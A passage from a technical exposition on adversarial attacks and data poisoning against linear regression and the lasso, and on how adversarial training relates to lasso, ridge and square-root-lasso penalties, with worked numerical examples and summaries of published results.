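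Finding the best such attack is a problem with two levels. The attacker chooses the data, the modeller fits coefficients to those data, and the attacker's success depends on the fitted coefficients. Li, Lai and Cui (2020), in *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression*, solve it for an attacker who adds one observation (x₀, y₀) to the training set. The attacker's budget η caps the Euclidean length of the new observation, including its response. With A = (XᵀX)⁻¹, the new coefficients are

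β + Ax₀(y₀ − x₀ᵀβ)/(1 + x₀ᵀAx₀).

The effect is large if the new response is far from the old model's prediction and the new feature vector is long enough to give the point influence. Both use up the budget, so the attacker has to balance them. The formula removes the lower level of the problem and leaves a ratio of two quadratic functions to optimise. Li and colleagues transform this nonconvex problem into one whose global optimum they obtain from the only negative eigenvalue of a certain matrix.

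In the small data set, their solution lowers the second coefficient from 0.5 to 0.126 with a budget of 1, and a budget of about 1.2 is enough to bring it to zero. Adding a fifth observation with features (0.8, 0.9) and response −0.2 nearly does this, giving coefficients of (2.552, −0.004). The added point is shorter than any of the original four, but the original model predicts a response of 2.85 for it.

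The same point also lowered the first coefficient by almost 0.45. Li and colleagues saw such side effects when they predicted the returns of the Istanbul Stock Exchange from seven international indices on 536 days. One added point with a budget of 0.1 or 0.2 changed the chosen coefficient far more than the best of 10,000 random points, but it also changed two other coefficients noticeably. To limit this, they added a penalty for moving the other coefficients. The penalty makes the problem harder because it replaces quadratics with fourth-degree polynomials, but they still found the global optimum using a sequence of convex approximations. With a budget of 1, the attack set the sixth coefficient to zero and left the others unchanged.

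These budgets are large relative to the data. An index typically moves by one or two per cent a day, so if returns are recorded as fractions, a point of length 0.2 is several times as long as an ordinary day's record, and a point of length 1 would be implausible. The attack shows how much one unchecked observation can change a coefficient, but a simple range check on the data would catch it.

### Rank-one changes to the whole feature matrix

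Li and colleagues also study an attacker who chooses vectors c and d and replaces X by X + cdᵀ. The FGSM change −δsvᵀ has this form, as do deleting a feature, rescaling a feature and altering a single entry. The budget now limits the square root of the sum of squared changes to the entries of X, which equals δ√(np) for FGSM.

If the budget reaches the smallest singular value of X, the attacker can make a coefficient as large as they like. The smallest singular value measures how far X is from having redundant features, and it is 2 in the small data set. An attacker with a budget of 1.98 can shrink x₂ to a hundredth of its size, which raises its refitted coefficient from 0.5 to 50.

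For n observations of p uncorrelated features with mean square one, where n is much larger than p, the smallest singular value of the data matrix is about √n. The perturbation from an FGSM attack has a Frobenius norm of that size when δ is about 1/√p, or 0.1 for a hundred features. A different perturbation with the same norm could push a coefficient to any value. If the features are correlated, a smaller perturbation is enough.

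Below the threshold, the problem has no closed-form solution. Li and colleagues alternate between finding the best c for a fixed d and the best d for a fixed c. On the stock data, this method found better solutions than projected gradient descent and converged several orders of magnitude faster. They prove only that it converges to a critical point, so a stronger attack may exist.

### Changing which features the lasso selects

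Changing a coefficient matters more in the lasso, because a coefficient that reaches zero removes its feature from the model. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of LASSO Based Feature Selection* (Li, Lai and Cui, 2020), the attacker chooses which coefficients to suppress, which to promote and which to keep unchanged. The attacker then looks for changes to the responses and features that minimise a weighted sum. The sum rises with the size of the suppressed coefficients and with any change to those meant to stay the same, and it falls as the promoted coefficients get larger.

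The attacker needs to know how each lasso coefficient responds to a small change in the training data. A coefficient may stay at zero as the data change and then start to move, so the response has a kink where the coefficient leaves zero. Li and colleagues replace the lasso penalty with a smooth approximation that can be tightened gradually, compute the gradient from it, and use projected gradient descent to improve the attack.

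In the first experiment, on synthetic data with 30 observations and 50 features, ten of them relevant, the attacker tried to promote one randomly chosen coefficient and suppress another. Lower values of the attacker's objective mean a more successful attack. With the total absolute change limited to 5, altering only the responses gave an objective of 0.0095, and altering only the features gave −0.0969. Altering both, with a limit of 5 for each, gave −0.2291.

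A test on real data used the light spectra of 60 gasoline samples, measured at 401 wavelengths, to predict octane ratings. Neighbouring wavelengths are highly correlated, so one can easily replace another in the model. The attack suppressed two important wavelengths and brought in two that the lasso had left out. R² on the test data fell from 0.979 to 0.694, but the size of the drop is uncertain because the test set held only 12 samples.

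In another experiment, the attack could change each entry by at most 0.2, a limit closer to FGSM's. The model was a sparse group lasso, a variant that selects whole groups of features as well as single ones, and it predicted the temperature in Brazil from six weather variables at each of 403 ocean locations. The reported errors imply that 0.2 is about a quarter of the standard deviation of the temperature series. Without an attack, the model relied most on a location just off the Brazilian coast. The attack suppressed that location and promoted a different one, and R² on later data fell from 0.55 to 0.37. Someone interpreting the attacked model would draw the wrong conclusion about which part of the ocean matters, and the drop in accuracy might not be large enough to make them suspicious.

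Li and colleagues argue that such attacks are hard to detect. In their example, 30 sensors locate four signal sources. The attack hid one source and created a false one, and the altered measurements looked as if they contained only ordinary noise. But the attack could change each measurement by up to 1.5, while the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, so anyone who knew the noise level would probably notice changes close to 1.5.

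### Poisoned observations and trimming

Jagielski and colleagues designed their attack to change the model's predictions rather than particular coefficients. The attacker adds observations to the training set and keeps their features and responses within the normal range of the data, so a range check does not catch them. The attack raised the mean squared error by a factor of up to 155.7. In a case study on the blood thinner warfarin, it changed the doses of 75% of patients by 93% on average.

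The TRIM defence fits the model, keeps the observations with the smallest residuals, refits on those, and repeats until nothing changes. It brought the error to within 1% of that of an unpoisoned model. If a fifth of the training set is poisoned, the optimal solution to the trimming problem is guaranteed to fit at least three quarters of the clean observations with a mean squared error no more than a third above the original training loss. TRIM may not reach that solution.

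TRIM depends on having enough clean observations to keep. Attack-then-refit moves every observation slightly, so there is no clean subset to find.

### Whether the lasso can still find the relevant features

A modeller may still be able to recover the support (the features whose true coefficients are not zero) when all the training data are corrupted. Maurya and Honorio (2024), in *A Theoretical Study of the Effects of Adversarial Attacks on Sparse Regression*, prove that a few samples are enough to recover the support under deterministic attacks that maximise the loss, such as FGSM.

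The rank-one formula makes this plausible. If FGSM attacks the true coefficients, the entry of v is zero for every irrelevant feature, so the attack leaves those features unchanged. If it attacks a least-squares fit, each irrelevant feature has a small accidental coefficient, which the attack pushes past zero. With orthogonal features of mean square one, sign balance, δ = 0.1 and an average absolute residual of 2, a coefficient of 0.02 becomes roughly −0.18. These false coefficients all have a size of about δ·mean|e|, so a lasso penalty slightly more than twice that size removes them. True coefficients survive both the attack and the penalty if they are large enough.

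Maurya and Honorio therefore turn to a more dangerous adversary, who draws a random perturbation for each observation and may let it depend on the clean features. Their analysis rests on three assumptions:

- The perturbations average zero and are sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are no more common than under some normal distribution.
- The covariance matrix of the relevant features is positive definite, so none of them is redundant.
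- No irrelevant feature comes too close to a weighted sum of the relevant ones, a condition known as mutual incoherence.

An earlier version of the paper (2022) shows that, when k of p features are relevant, the lasso recovers the support with a number of samples proportional to k² log p, or to k log p if the data are Gaussian. This result also requires λ to exceed a lower bound. Because the number of samples grows with the logarithm of p, adding many more irrelevant features requires few extra samples.

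The adversary can raise the number of samples needed by corrupting only irrelevant features, which have no effect on the response. It can add a multiple of a relevant feature to an irrelevant one, which makes the two harder to tell apart. It can also add a lot of random noise to an irrelevant feature, which increases the feature's scale and therefore its chance correlation with the noise in the response. The lasso then needs either a larger penalty or more data to keep that feature out.

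Whether the lasso or the adversary wins depends, according to Maurya and Honorio, on the covariance between the perturbations and the clean data. To see why, write z = x + d for the attacked features, where d is the perturbation. The response is then

y = xᵀβ + noise = zᵀβ + (noise − dᵀβ).

To the modeller, the attack adds −dᵀβ to the error. An adversary who can choose how d depends on x can also control how this added term relates to the attacked features.

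If the extra error is uncorrelated with every attacked feature, it only makes the data noisier, and the lasso still recovers the support (the set of relevant features) given enough samples. If it is correlated with an irrelevant feature, that feature appears to predict the response, and more data make the false relationship look more certain. Suppose the attacked features are orthogonal with mean square one, and the average product of an irrelevant feature with the extra error is 0.3. The lasso then needs a λ of at least 0.6 to exclude that feature, which also removes any relevant feature whose coefficient would otherwise come out below 0.3. More samples do not fix this, so the lasso fails to recover the support whenever the true coefficients are small enough. Maurya and Honorio also derive a condition that any method must meet to recover the support.

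Two related results suggest that an adversary's power depends on what it can see. *Separating Oblivious and Adaptive Models of Variable Selection* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies how many samples are needed to estimate k relevant coefficients with a small error in each one. About k log p samples are enough for any one set of coefficients fixed in advance, but any algorithm needs at least about k² for a guarantee that covers all sets at once, including one chosen after seeing the features. The setting differs from that of Maurya and Honorio, so this does not prove that their k² is necessary, but it makes the gap between k and k² look less like a weakness of their proof. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proves that, for lasso feature selection on Gaussian data, an attacker who knows only the distribution is weaker than one who has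 also seen the training set. Attack-then-refit requires access to the training set because it uses the sign of every residual.

The modeller is much better off if the adversary can change only some of the observations, even by unlimited amounts. *Provable Guarantees For Robust Feature Selection in Sparse Linear Models in High-Dimensions* (Maurya, Barik and Honorio, 2026) combines trimming with a lasso penalty and proves that the method recovers the support when an adversary arbitrarily changes the features and responses of a constant fraction of the sample. Finding the best subset to keep is computationally intractable, but the paper shows that any local optimum of a relaxed version of the problem is good enough. The number of samples needed again grows only with the logarithm of p.

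## Why training against the attack acts like a penalty

The exact formula for the worst attack lets us write adversarial training as an ordinary minimisation without an attacker. The loss is the mean squared error plus two terms that grow with the coefficients and act much like a lasso or ridge penalty.

### The loss, term by term

For per-feature limits, the average worst-case loss is

(1/n) Σᵢ (|eᵢ| + δ‖β‖₁)² = mean e² + 2δ‖β‖₁·mean|e| + δ²‖β‖₁².

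This is the attacked error from before, but β can now vary, and the residuals vary with it. The lasso minimises the mean of e² plus λ‖β‖₁.

The adversarial loss and the lasso objective both contain the mean squared error. In the middle term, 2δ·mean|e| multiplies ‖β‖₁, as λ does in the lasso. λ is fixed, but mean|e| depends on β, so the penalty on coefficients of a given size is smaller when the model fits well. The lasso has no equivalent of the last term, δ²‖β‖₁², but this term is small when δ‖β‖₁ is well below the average absolute residual, as in the earlier attack with δ = 0.1.

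In the small data set the comparison becomes exact. As long as |3 − β₁| + |0.5 − β₂| is below 2, no residual changes sign and the average absolute residual stays at 2, so the loss is

4 + (β₁ − 3)² + (β₂ − 0.5)² + 4δ‖β‖₁ + δ²‖β‖₁².

Apart from the mean squared error, this depends on the coefficients only through ‖β‖₁. Suppose the minimum has ‖β‖₁ = t. No nearby coefficients with ‖β‖₁ ≤ t can have a smaller mean squared error, because they would then have a smaller adversarial loss too. The solution is therefore also the lasso solution in Tibshirani's original form, with the cap set to t. (The next section works out which λ this corresponds to.)

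For Euclidean limits, the loss is

mean e² + 2δ‖β‖₂·mean|e| + δ²‖β‖₂².

The last term is a ridge penalty with λ = δ². Ridge regression with this λ has an attacked error at most twice the smallest possible, by the bounds of Ribeiro and Schön. This guarantee is loose because it leaves out the middle term, which often causes most of the shrinkage. At δ = 0.1, Euclidean adversarial training shrinks both coefficients in the small data set by 7.5%, to (2.775, 0.462). Ridge regression with λ = 0.01 shrinks them by only 1% and would need λ ≈ 0.081 to match.

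The middle term also contains ‖β‖₂, whereas ridge regression uses its square. The unsquared norm has a kink only at β = 0, so a strong enough attack sends all the coefficients to zero together. Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, saw this when they predicted the progression of diabetes in 442 patients from ten measurements. Under Euclidean attacks, all ten coefficients became zero at δ ≈ 0.3, while the ridge coefficients shrank gradually as λ rose. Under per-feature attacks, some coefficients reached zero before others, and a plot of the coefficients against δ looked very much like the lasso's plot against λ.

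### When one refit is enough

In the small data set, one refit at δ = 0.1 was enough to reach the adversarially trained coefficients, (2.770, 0.270). To see why, write s for the residual signs and v for the coefficient signs of the model that the attacker used. With those perturbations frozen, a candidate β has the loss

frozen(β) = (1/n) Σᵢ (eᵢ + δsᵢvᵀβ)².

The frozen loss can't exceed the adversarial loss, since the frozen perturbation is only one of those the attacker could choose. The two are equal if the residuals of β still have the signs s and no coefficient has changed sign. Attack-then-refit finds the β̃ that minimises the frozen loss. If no sign has changed at β̃, then for every β

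adversarial(β) ≥ frozen(β) ≥ frozen(β̃) = adversarial(β̃),

and β̃ also solves the adversarial training problem. The argument still works if a coefficient lands exactly on zero, as happens at δ = 0.2.

At δ = 0.3 the refit's second coefficient becomes negative and the two methods part ways.

| Coefficients at δ = 0.3 | Error with frozen perturbations | Error under a fresh attack |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares (3, 0.5) | 9.303 | 9.303 |
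| Attack-then-refit (2.225, −0.275) | 7.883 | 8.765 |
| Adversarial training (2.202, 0) | 7.966 | 7.966 |

The refitted model does best on the perturbations it was fitted to, but a new attack reverses the perturbation of x₂ and raises the model's error by almost 0.9.

The same reversal makes β₂ exactly zero. With β₁ held at 2.202, raising β₂ from zero lowers the mean squared error at a rate of 1 per unit but raises the attack terms at 1.596, so the loss increases at 0.596. Lowering β₂ from zero raises the mean squared error at a rate of 1. If the perturbations are frozen, the attack terms depend on β₁ + β₂ and fall at 1.596, so a negative β₂ reduces the loss. If the attacker recomputes the perturbations, the attack terms depend on |β₁| + |β₂| and rise at 1.596 instead, so the loss increases in this direction too, at 2.596.

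Ribeiro and Schön prove that the adversarial loss is convex, so a minimum of this kind is also the global minimum. Repeated refitting did not reach it because each refit uses the slope on only one side of the kink.

### Other loss functions

Ribeiro and colleagues prove a version of the formula for any loss L that is convex in the prediction (and lower-semicontinuous, a technical condition that the usual losses meet):

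max L((x + Δx)ᵀβ) over ‖Δx‖ ≤ δ = the larger of L(xᵀβ − δ‖β‖\*) and L(xᵀβ + δ‖β‖\*).

The attacker can move the prediction by up to δ‖β‖\* in either direction. A convex loss is largest at one end of that range, so if the loss ℓ(|e|) also never falls as the error |e| grows, its largest value is ℓ(|e| + δ‖β‖\*).

Absolute error gives the simplest case. The average worst-case loss is then

mean|e| + δ‖β‖\*,

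which is an ordinary penalised regression with λ = δ, whatever the data. With squared error, the residual and the norm are added before squaring, and this creates the product ‖β‖\*·mean|e|. All the conditions below are ways of making sure that mean|e| does not interfere.

### Conditions for exact equivalence with the lasso

The most general condition that Ribeiro and colleagues give is sign balance. If no residual of the adversarially trained model is zero and Xᵀs = 0, the same coefficients also minimise

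mean e² + (δ‖β‖\* + sᵀy/n)²,

with s held fixed. Under sign balance, sᵀy/n is just the average absolute residual. The coefficients enter the squared bracket only through their norm, so per-feature attacks give a lasso solution and Euclidean attacks give a ridge solution.

Sign balance is awkward to check in advance because it involves the residuals of the solution. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore put a narrower result in the main text of their paper, with three conditions:

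- All responses are positive.
- The features are centred, so that each column of X averages zero.
- The coefficients are small enough that ‖β‖\* ≤ yᵢ/‖xᵢ‖ for every observation.

The bound on the coefficients keeps every prediction at or below its response. Ignoring the borderline case of zero, all residuals are then positive, so s is a vector of ones and centring the features is enough for sign balance. The average absolute residual then equals the average response.

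These conditions rarely hold when a model has an intercept. Adversarial training sets the intercept so that the attacked residuals sum to zero, which is impossible if they are all positive. The result therefore applies to models without an intercept, which predict zero for an observation with average features even though every response is positive.

Adding 10 to each response in the small data set gives 15.5, 10.5, 5.5 and 8.5, and all three conditions hold. Without an intercept, the average absolute residual is 10 instead of 2, and adversarial training at δ = 0.1 gives the coefficients (1.980, 0). This is exactly a lasso solution, but the heavy shrinkage comes from the missing intercept, not the noise. With an intercept of 10, the coefficients return to (2.770, 0.270).

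The diabetes data have positive responses and normalised features, so the result applies to part of the plotted path. Ribeiro and colleagues marked this part, where no prediction is larger in absolute value than its response. Adversarial training and the lasso were extremely similar outside it too.

They explain this with an approximate version for features drawn independently from a distribution symmetric around zero. Flipping the sign of such a feature vector does not change its distribution, so sᵢxᵢ should average to zero in a large sample, and sign balance should hold approximately.

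This argument relies on the residual signs being independent of the features, but shrinkage makes them dependent. Suppose a standard normal feature has a true coefficient of 3 and a fitted coefficient of 2.5, and the noise is normal with standard deviation 2. The residual is then the noise plus 0.5x, which is positive more often when x is positive. As the number of observations grows, the average of sᵢxᵢ approaches about 0.19 rather than zero. This average is roughly proportional to the amount of shrinkage, so the approximation is good for weak attacks, but more data alone do not make the two methods agree.

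### Limits on rows and limits on columns

Robust regression, an older field than adversarial training, asks which coefficients do best if an unknown matrix Δ corrupts the features:

minimise over β the maximum of ‖y − (X + Δ)β‖₂ over all allowed Δ.

The penalty depends on which matrices Δ are allowed. If each row of Δ has its own limit, the maximum splits into one attack per observation, and the problem is the same as adversarial training.

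Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, limit the columns instead. The corruption of feature j may have a Euclidean length of at most cⱼ across the whole data set, and they prove that the worst case is

‖y − Xβ‖₂ + Σⱼ cⱼ|βⱼ|.

In the proof, the corruption changes the residual vector by a sum of the corruption's columns, each multiplied by its coefficient, so by the triangle inequality the vector's length can grow by at most Σⱼ cⱼ|βⱼ|. The attacker reaches this bound by pointing every column of the corruption along the residual vector, with the sign that lengthens it. If every cⱼ is δ√n, dividing the worst-case length by √n gives √MSE + δ‖β‖₁, the square-root lasso with λ = δ. Ribeiro and colleagues leave out the factor √n when they restate the theorem in 2023, although they define the square-root lasso with the mean squared error. The theorem now appears in textbooks,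 including *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026).

| Limit on the perturbation matrix | Loss to minimise | Can single coefficients be exactly zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Each entry at most δ | mean (\|e\| + δ‖β‖₁)² | Yes |
| Each row has length at most δ | mean (\|e\| + δ‖β‖₂)² | Not in general |
| Each column has length at most δ√n | √MSE + δ‖β‖₁ | Yes |
| Whole matrix has length at most δ√n | √MSE + δ‖β‖₂ | Not in general |

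Length here means the square root of the sum of squared entries. Xu and colleagues remarked that earlier work with limits on rows or on the whole matrix had not produced sparse solutions. The table shows that limits on rows can produce exact zeros, but only if each feature has its own limit instead of sharing one. With a shared limit, the attacker uses almost none of it on a feature with a tiny coefficient, so keeping that coefficient adds almost nothing to the penalty.

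Separate limits also help when features have different units. If one column is in metres and another in seconds, each cⱼ can match the measurement error in its own column, so less reliable features receive a heavier penalty.

Xu and colleagues use robustness to give another explanation of why some coefficients are zero. A feature can have a coefficient of zero in an optimal solution if some allowed corruption would make it irrelevant, because the coefficients have to do well under the worst allowed corruption, which may be that one.

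Squaring the square-root lasso's objective makes it easy to compare with adversarial training:

mean e² + 2δ‖β‖₁·√MSE + δ²‖β‖₁².

The only difference is that the root mean squared residual replaces the average absolute residual. The square-root lasso's attacker is stronger because a column can have length δ√n even if some of its entries exceed δ. FGSM moves every observation by δ, while the worst column-limited corruption moves each observation in proportion to its residual. If the residuals have sizes 1, 1, 1 and 5, the column-limited corruption moves the first three observations by 0.38δ and the fourth by 1.89δ.

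However, a stronger attacker does not always shrink the coefficients more. At δ = 0.1 in the small data set, the square-root lasso gives coefficients of (2.798, 0.298), slightly larger than those from adversarial training. Moving away from least squares raises the root mean squared residual, which discourages shrinkage, but leaves the average absolute residual at 2.

*Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* covers the cases between the square-root lasso and adversarial training. The attacker moves observation i by up to tᵢ, and these limits must satisfy (mean tᵢʳ)^(1/r) ≤ δ. Setting r = 2 gives the square-root lasso, and letting r go to infinity gives adversarial training.

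The family does not extend below r = 2 because the paper's attacker works on the distribution of the data and may move any fraction of it. If r is below 2, the attacker can make the squared error grow without limit by moving a tiny fraction of the data very far, which uses little of the budget.

### Logistic regression

In logistic regression, the loss for an observation with margin m is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the attack lowers the margin by δ‖β‖₁. Adversarial training therefore minimises the average of

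log(1 + exp(δ‖β‖₁ − m)).

The term δ‖β‖₁ looks like a lasso penalty, but it is inside the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that the penalty can therefore fade away if the model makes confident, correct predictions. The table shows this for δ‖β‖₁ = 1.

| Margin | Loss without attack | Loss under attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 (confidently wrong) | 5.007 | 6.002 | 0.996 |
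| 0 (undecided) | 0.693 | 1.313 | 0.620 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.313 | 0.186 |
| 5 (confidently right) | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.011 |

Adding the penalty δ‖β‖₁ would raise the loss by 1 in every row. Adversarial training raises the loss by nearly as much for confidently misclassified points, but by almost nothing for confidently correct ones.

The penalty effect can fade completely. Suppose some β classifies every training point with a margin above δ‖β‖₁. Scaling β up increases the margins and δ‖β‖₁ by the same factor, so the gap between them also grows by that factor, and we can bring the attacked loss as close to zero as we like. The loss then has no minimum at any finite β, whereas with an added penalty it always has one. Squared error behaves differently, because even a perfectly predicted observation has an attacked loss of δ²‖β‖₁².

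However, the penalty does not always fade. Goodfellow and colleagues note that adversarial training makes an underfitting model worse, because its margins stay small and the penalty stays active.

Their printed formula for this loss has a sign error when y = −1. It multiplies δ‖β‖₁ by the label y, so the attack reduces the loss for that label. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) gives the correct formula, in which the attack lowers the margin for both labels.

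### The early comparison with weight decay

In networks that recognise handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues also compared adversarial training with an added ℓ₁ penalty (known as ℓ₁ weight decay in neural network research). Adversarial training worked well with δ = 0.25. Even a weight-decay coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer was too large, and the network's error on its training data stayed above 5%. Smaller coefficients allowed the network to train but brought no benefit.

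They concluded that weight decay overestimates the damage an attacker can do. Its penalty doesn't shrink as predictions become more confident, and with several classes it penalises the model as if one perturbation could do full damage to every output. They argued that the overestimate is even larger in a deep network.

The attack size of 0.25 and the penalty weight of 0.0025 are not directly comparable, because the first measures a change in pixel brightness and the second sets the penalty per unit of coefficient size. In logistic regression, the attack pushes the coefficients towards zero with a strength equal to the attack size δ times the average probability that the model gives to the wrong class under attack. If that probability is 1%, an attack of size 0.25 has the same strength as a penalty weight of 0.0025. The networks in the experiment were not linear, so this is only a rough guide,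 but it shows that the two settings could be similar in strength.

*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) returned to the logistic regression on 3s and 7s. An attack along the actual gradient caused almost the same error rate as FGSM while distorting the images less, partly because FGSM also changes border pixels whose coefficients are close to zero. The choice of norm also matters for the defence, because ℓ₁ weight decay corresponds to an attacker who changes all those pixels by the full amount, while a Euclidean penalty corresponds to one who barely changes them.

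*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) tested a Euclidean penalty on LeNet, a small digit-recognition network. Raising the weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.1 increased the Euclidean norm of the perturbations needed to change the network's answers, and made those perturbations more meaningful to a human observer. The paper says heavy weight decay is not a complete solution, but its result is more favourable than that of Goodfellow and colleagues, who had found no useful setting for the ℓ₁ penalty.

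## How attack size converts into penalty weight

The attack size δ has the units of a feature, such as metres or pixel brightness. The lasso's λ has those units times the units of the response, because the lasso adds λ‖β‖₁ to a squared error. Converting δ into λ therefore means multiplying it by a quantity in the units of the response. For per-feature attacks, this quantity is twice the average absolute residual under attack.

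### Matching the optimality conditions

Write xⱼ for column j of X. If a lasso coefficient βⱼ is positive, raising it slightly lowers the mean squared error at a rate of 2xⱼᵀe/n and raises the penalty at a rate of λ. At the minimum these rates are equal. Negative coefficients work the same way with the sign reversed, so every non-zero coefficient satisfies

xⱼᵀe/n = (λ/2) sign(βⱼ).

A coefficient of zero only needs xⱼᵀe/n to lie between −λ/2 and λ/2.

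In the adversarial loss, a change in βⱼ affects the mean squared error and both attack terms. The middle term, 2δ‖β‖₁·mean|e|, is a product, and both of its factors change. Differentiating the whole loss and halving the result gives a condition that Ribeiro and colleagues use in the proof of their error bound:

xⱼᵀe/n + δ‖β‖₁·xⱼᵀs/n = δ(mean|e| + δ‖β‖₁) sign(βⱼ),

where s again holds the signs of the residuals. Under sign balance the second term on the left is zero, and the condition is the same as the lasso's if

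λ = 2δ(mean|e| + δ‖β‖₁).

The term in brackets is the average absolute residual after the attack. At this λ, the two problems also have the same conditions for zero coefficients. Both problems are convex, so coefficients that meet the lasso's optimality conditions solve the lasso.

For Euclidean attacks the comparison is with ridge regression, whose condition is xⱼᵀe/n = λβⱼ. The right-hand side of the adversarial condition becomes δ(mean|e| + δ‖β‖₂)βⱼ/‖β‖₂, and under sign balance this gives

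λ = δ² + δ·mean|e|/‖β‖₂.

The δ² part is the ridge penalty already visible in the loss, and the other part comes from the middle term. In the small data set at δ = 0.1, the parts are 0.010 and 0.071, which add up to the λ ≈ 0.081 found earlier.

The residuals and coefficients in both formulas come from the adversarially trained model, so we can compute λ only after fitting that model. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore note that the map from δ to λ has no closed formula.

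### The exchange rate in the small data set

For per-feature attacks on the small data set, the conversion works out as follows.

| Attack size δ | Coefficients | Average absolute residual under attack | Effective λ | λ/δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (2.770, 0.270) | 2.30 | 0.46 | 4.6 |
| 0.2 | (2.5, 0) | 2.50 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 0.3 | (2.202, 0) | 2.66 | 1.60 | 5.3 |
| 1 | (0, 0) | 3.00 | 6.00 | 6.0 |

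The second coefficient reaches zero at δ = 0.2, and both are zero at δ = 1. In the last row, the model predicts zero for every observation, so the residuals equal the responses, whose average absolute value is 3.

The rate also depends on the noise. Suppose the residuals of the least-squares fit were ±4 instead of ±2, with the same coefficients of 3 and 0.5. An attack of size 0.1 would then correspond to λ = 0.85 instead of 0.46, and adversarial training would return coefficients of 2.574 and 0.074.

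The rate λ/δ varies within limits. The adversarially trained model cannot have a larger attacked loss than the model with all coefficients zero, whose loss is the mean of y² at any δ. The trained model's average absolute residual under attack is therefore at most the root mean square of the responses. This average is also at least the smallest average absolute residual that any coefficients can achieve without an attack. In the small data set, the average lies between 2 and 3.64, so λ/δ lies between 4 and 7.3.

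### Correcting for unbalanced signs

Without sign balance, the extra term in the optimality condition gives each feature its own effective weight. For a feature with a non-zero coefficient, this weight is

λⱼ = 2δ(mean|e| + δ‖β‖₁) − 2δ‖β‖₁ · sign(βⱼ)xⱼᵀs/n.

The correction usually lowers the weight, because shrinkage ties the signs of the residuals to the feature and makes sign(βⱼ)xⱼᵀs/n positive.

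In the earlier example of a standard normal feature, shrinking the coefficient from 3 to 2.5 made the average of sᵢxᵢ about 0.19. An attack size of about 0.27 produces this fit. The formula for sign balance gives λ = 1.26, and the correction subtracts 0.26. This leaves 1.00, the λ at which the lasso also returns 2.5.

With several features, the corrections differ from one feature to another, so adversarial training matches a lasso with unequal penalty weights. A lasso with a single λ may not reproduce it exactly.

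### The diabetes data

Ribeiro and colleagues avoid the conversion in one plot of the diabetes data by putting ‖β‖₁ on the horizontal axis instead of δ or λ, so that each method's coefficients appear above the same total size. The curves for per-feature adversarial training and the lasso are almost indistinguishable. They would coincide under exact sign balance, because an adversarially trained model would then be a lasso solution with the same ‖β‖₁. Any gap between the curves therefore comes from unbalanced signs.

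Their other plots use 1/δ and 1/λ on logarithmic axes, where a constant ratio λ/δ would only shift one set of curves sideways. The ratio varies, but we can estimate by how much. In a later test by Ribeiro and colleagues, a linear model's typical error on new diabetes patients was about 0.7 standard deviations of the response. If the residuals are roughly normal, their average absolute size is about 0.56 standard deviations. For a centred response, λ/δ then stays between roughly 1.1 and 2 standard deviations along the entire path. The paths look alike on these plots too because a factor of less than two is a short distance on a logarithmic axis.

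The Euclidean comparison with ridge regression behaves differently because its formula divides by ‖β‖₂, so the effective λ grows without limit as the coefficients approach zero. In the small data set, attack sizes of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 correspond to ridge weights of 0.08, 0.36 and 0.86, and at δ ≈ 1.01 no finite weight is large enough to match the attack. A limited range of δ therefore covers the long range of λ over which the ridge coefficients decay, which is why all ten diabetes coefficients collapse suddenly near δ = 0.3.

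### Attacks that remove every coefficient

To find the attack size that sets all coefficients to zero, start at β = 0 and take a small step u. The residuals at the start are the responses. The step lowers the mean squared error at a rate of 2uᵀXᵀy/n and raises the middle term at a rate of 2δ‖u‖\*·mean|y|. The last attack term depends on the square of the step, so it is negligible here. Zero is optimal if no direction u gives a net gain, which is the case exactly when

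δ ≥ ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖₁.

The numerator of the threshold is the size of Xᵀy, measured in the norm that limits the attacker. This is the largest absolute entry of Xᵀy for per-feature attacks and the length of Xᵀy for Euclidean attacks. Ridge regression has no such threshold because its penalty also depends on the square of the step.

In the small data set, Xᵀy = (12, 2) and ‖y‖₁ = 12, so the per-feature threshold is 1. An attacker with δ = 1 can move every value of x₁ from ±1 to 0, which leaves the feature with no information. More generally, the per-feature threshold never exceeds the largest absolute entry of X.

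*Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* extends the threshold to the family of methods ranging from the square-root lasso to adversarial training. For the square-root lasso, the denominator is √n‖y‖₂ instead of ‖y‖₁. Because √n‖y‖₂ is at least as large as ‖y‖₁, the square-root lasso's threshold for setting all coefficients to zero is the same or lower. In the small data set, its threshold is 0.82.

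The lasso lowers the first coefficient steadily to zero as λ increases, whereas adversarial training lowers it in stages. Under adversarial training, the coefficient falls to 1.5 at δ ≈ 0.54 and stays there until δ ≈ 0.67. At 1.5 the model predicts observation 4 exactly, and the loss has a kink because it contains the absolute value of the residual. The coefficient then falls to 0.5 at δ ≈ 0.92, where the model fits observation 2 exactly, and stays there until δ = 1. At δ = 1 every value between 0.5 and 0 gives the same loss, and for larger δ only zero is optimal.

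The conversion is therefore not one-to-one. The lasso solution for λ = 3 corresponds to an interval of attack sizes. The solutions for λ between 5 and 6 appear only at δ = 1, where they tie.

### Small attacks and exact fits

With more features than observations, the model can fit every observation exactly, and the kinks have a larger effect. Ribeiro and colleagues explain it with a single observation whose response is 1 and whose feature vector x has Euclidean length 1. The best coefficient vector points along x, so write β = ax. Under a Euclidean attack the loss is

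(|1 − a| + δ|a|)².

Between a = 0 and a = 1, the expression in brackets equals 1 − (1 − δ)a, which is a straight line. If δ is below 1, the line slopes down and the minimum is at a = 1, where the model fits the observation exactly. If δ is above 1, the line slopes up and the minimum is at a = 0. The solution therefore jumps from a = 1 to a = 0 as δ passes 1. Ridge regression gives a = 1/(1 + λ), which decreases smoothly as λ grows and stays strictly between 0 and 1 for any positive finite λ.

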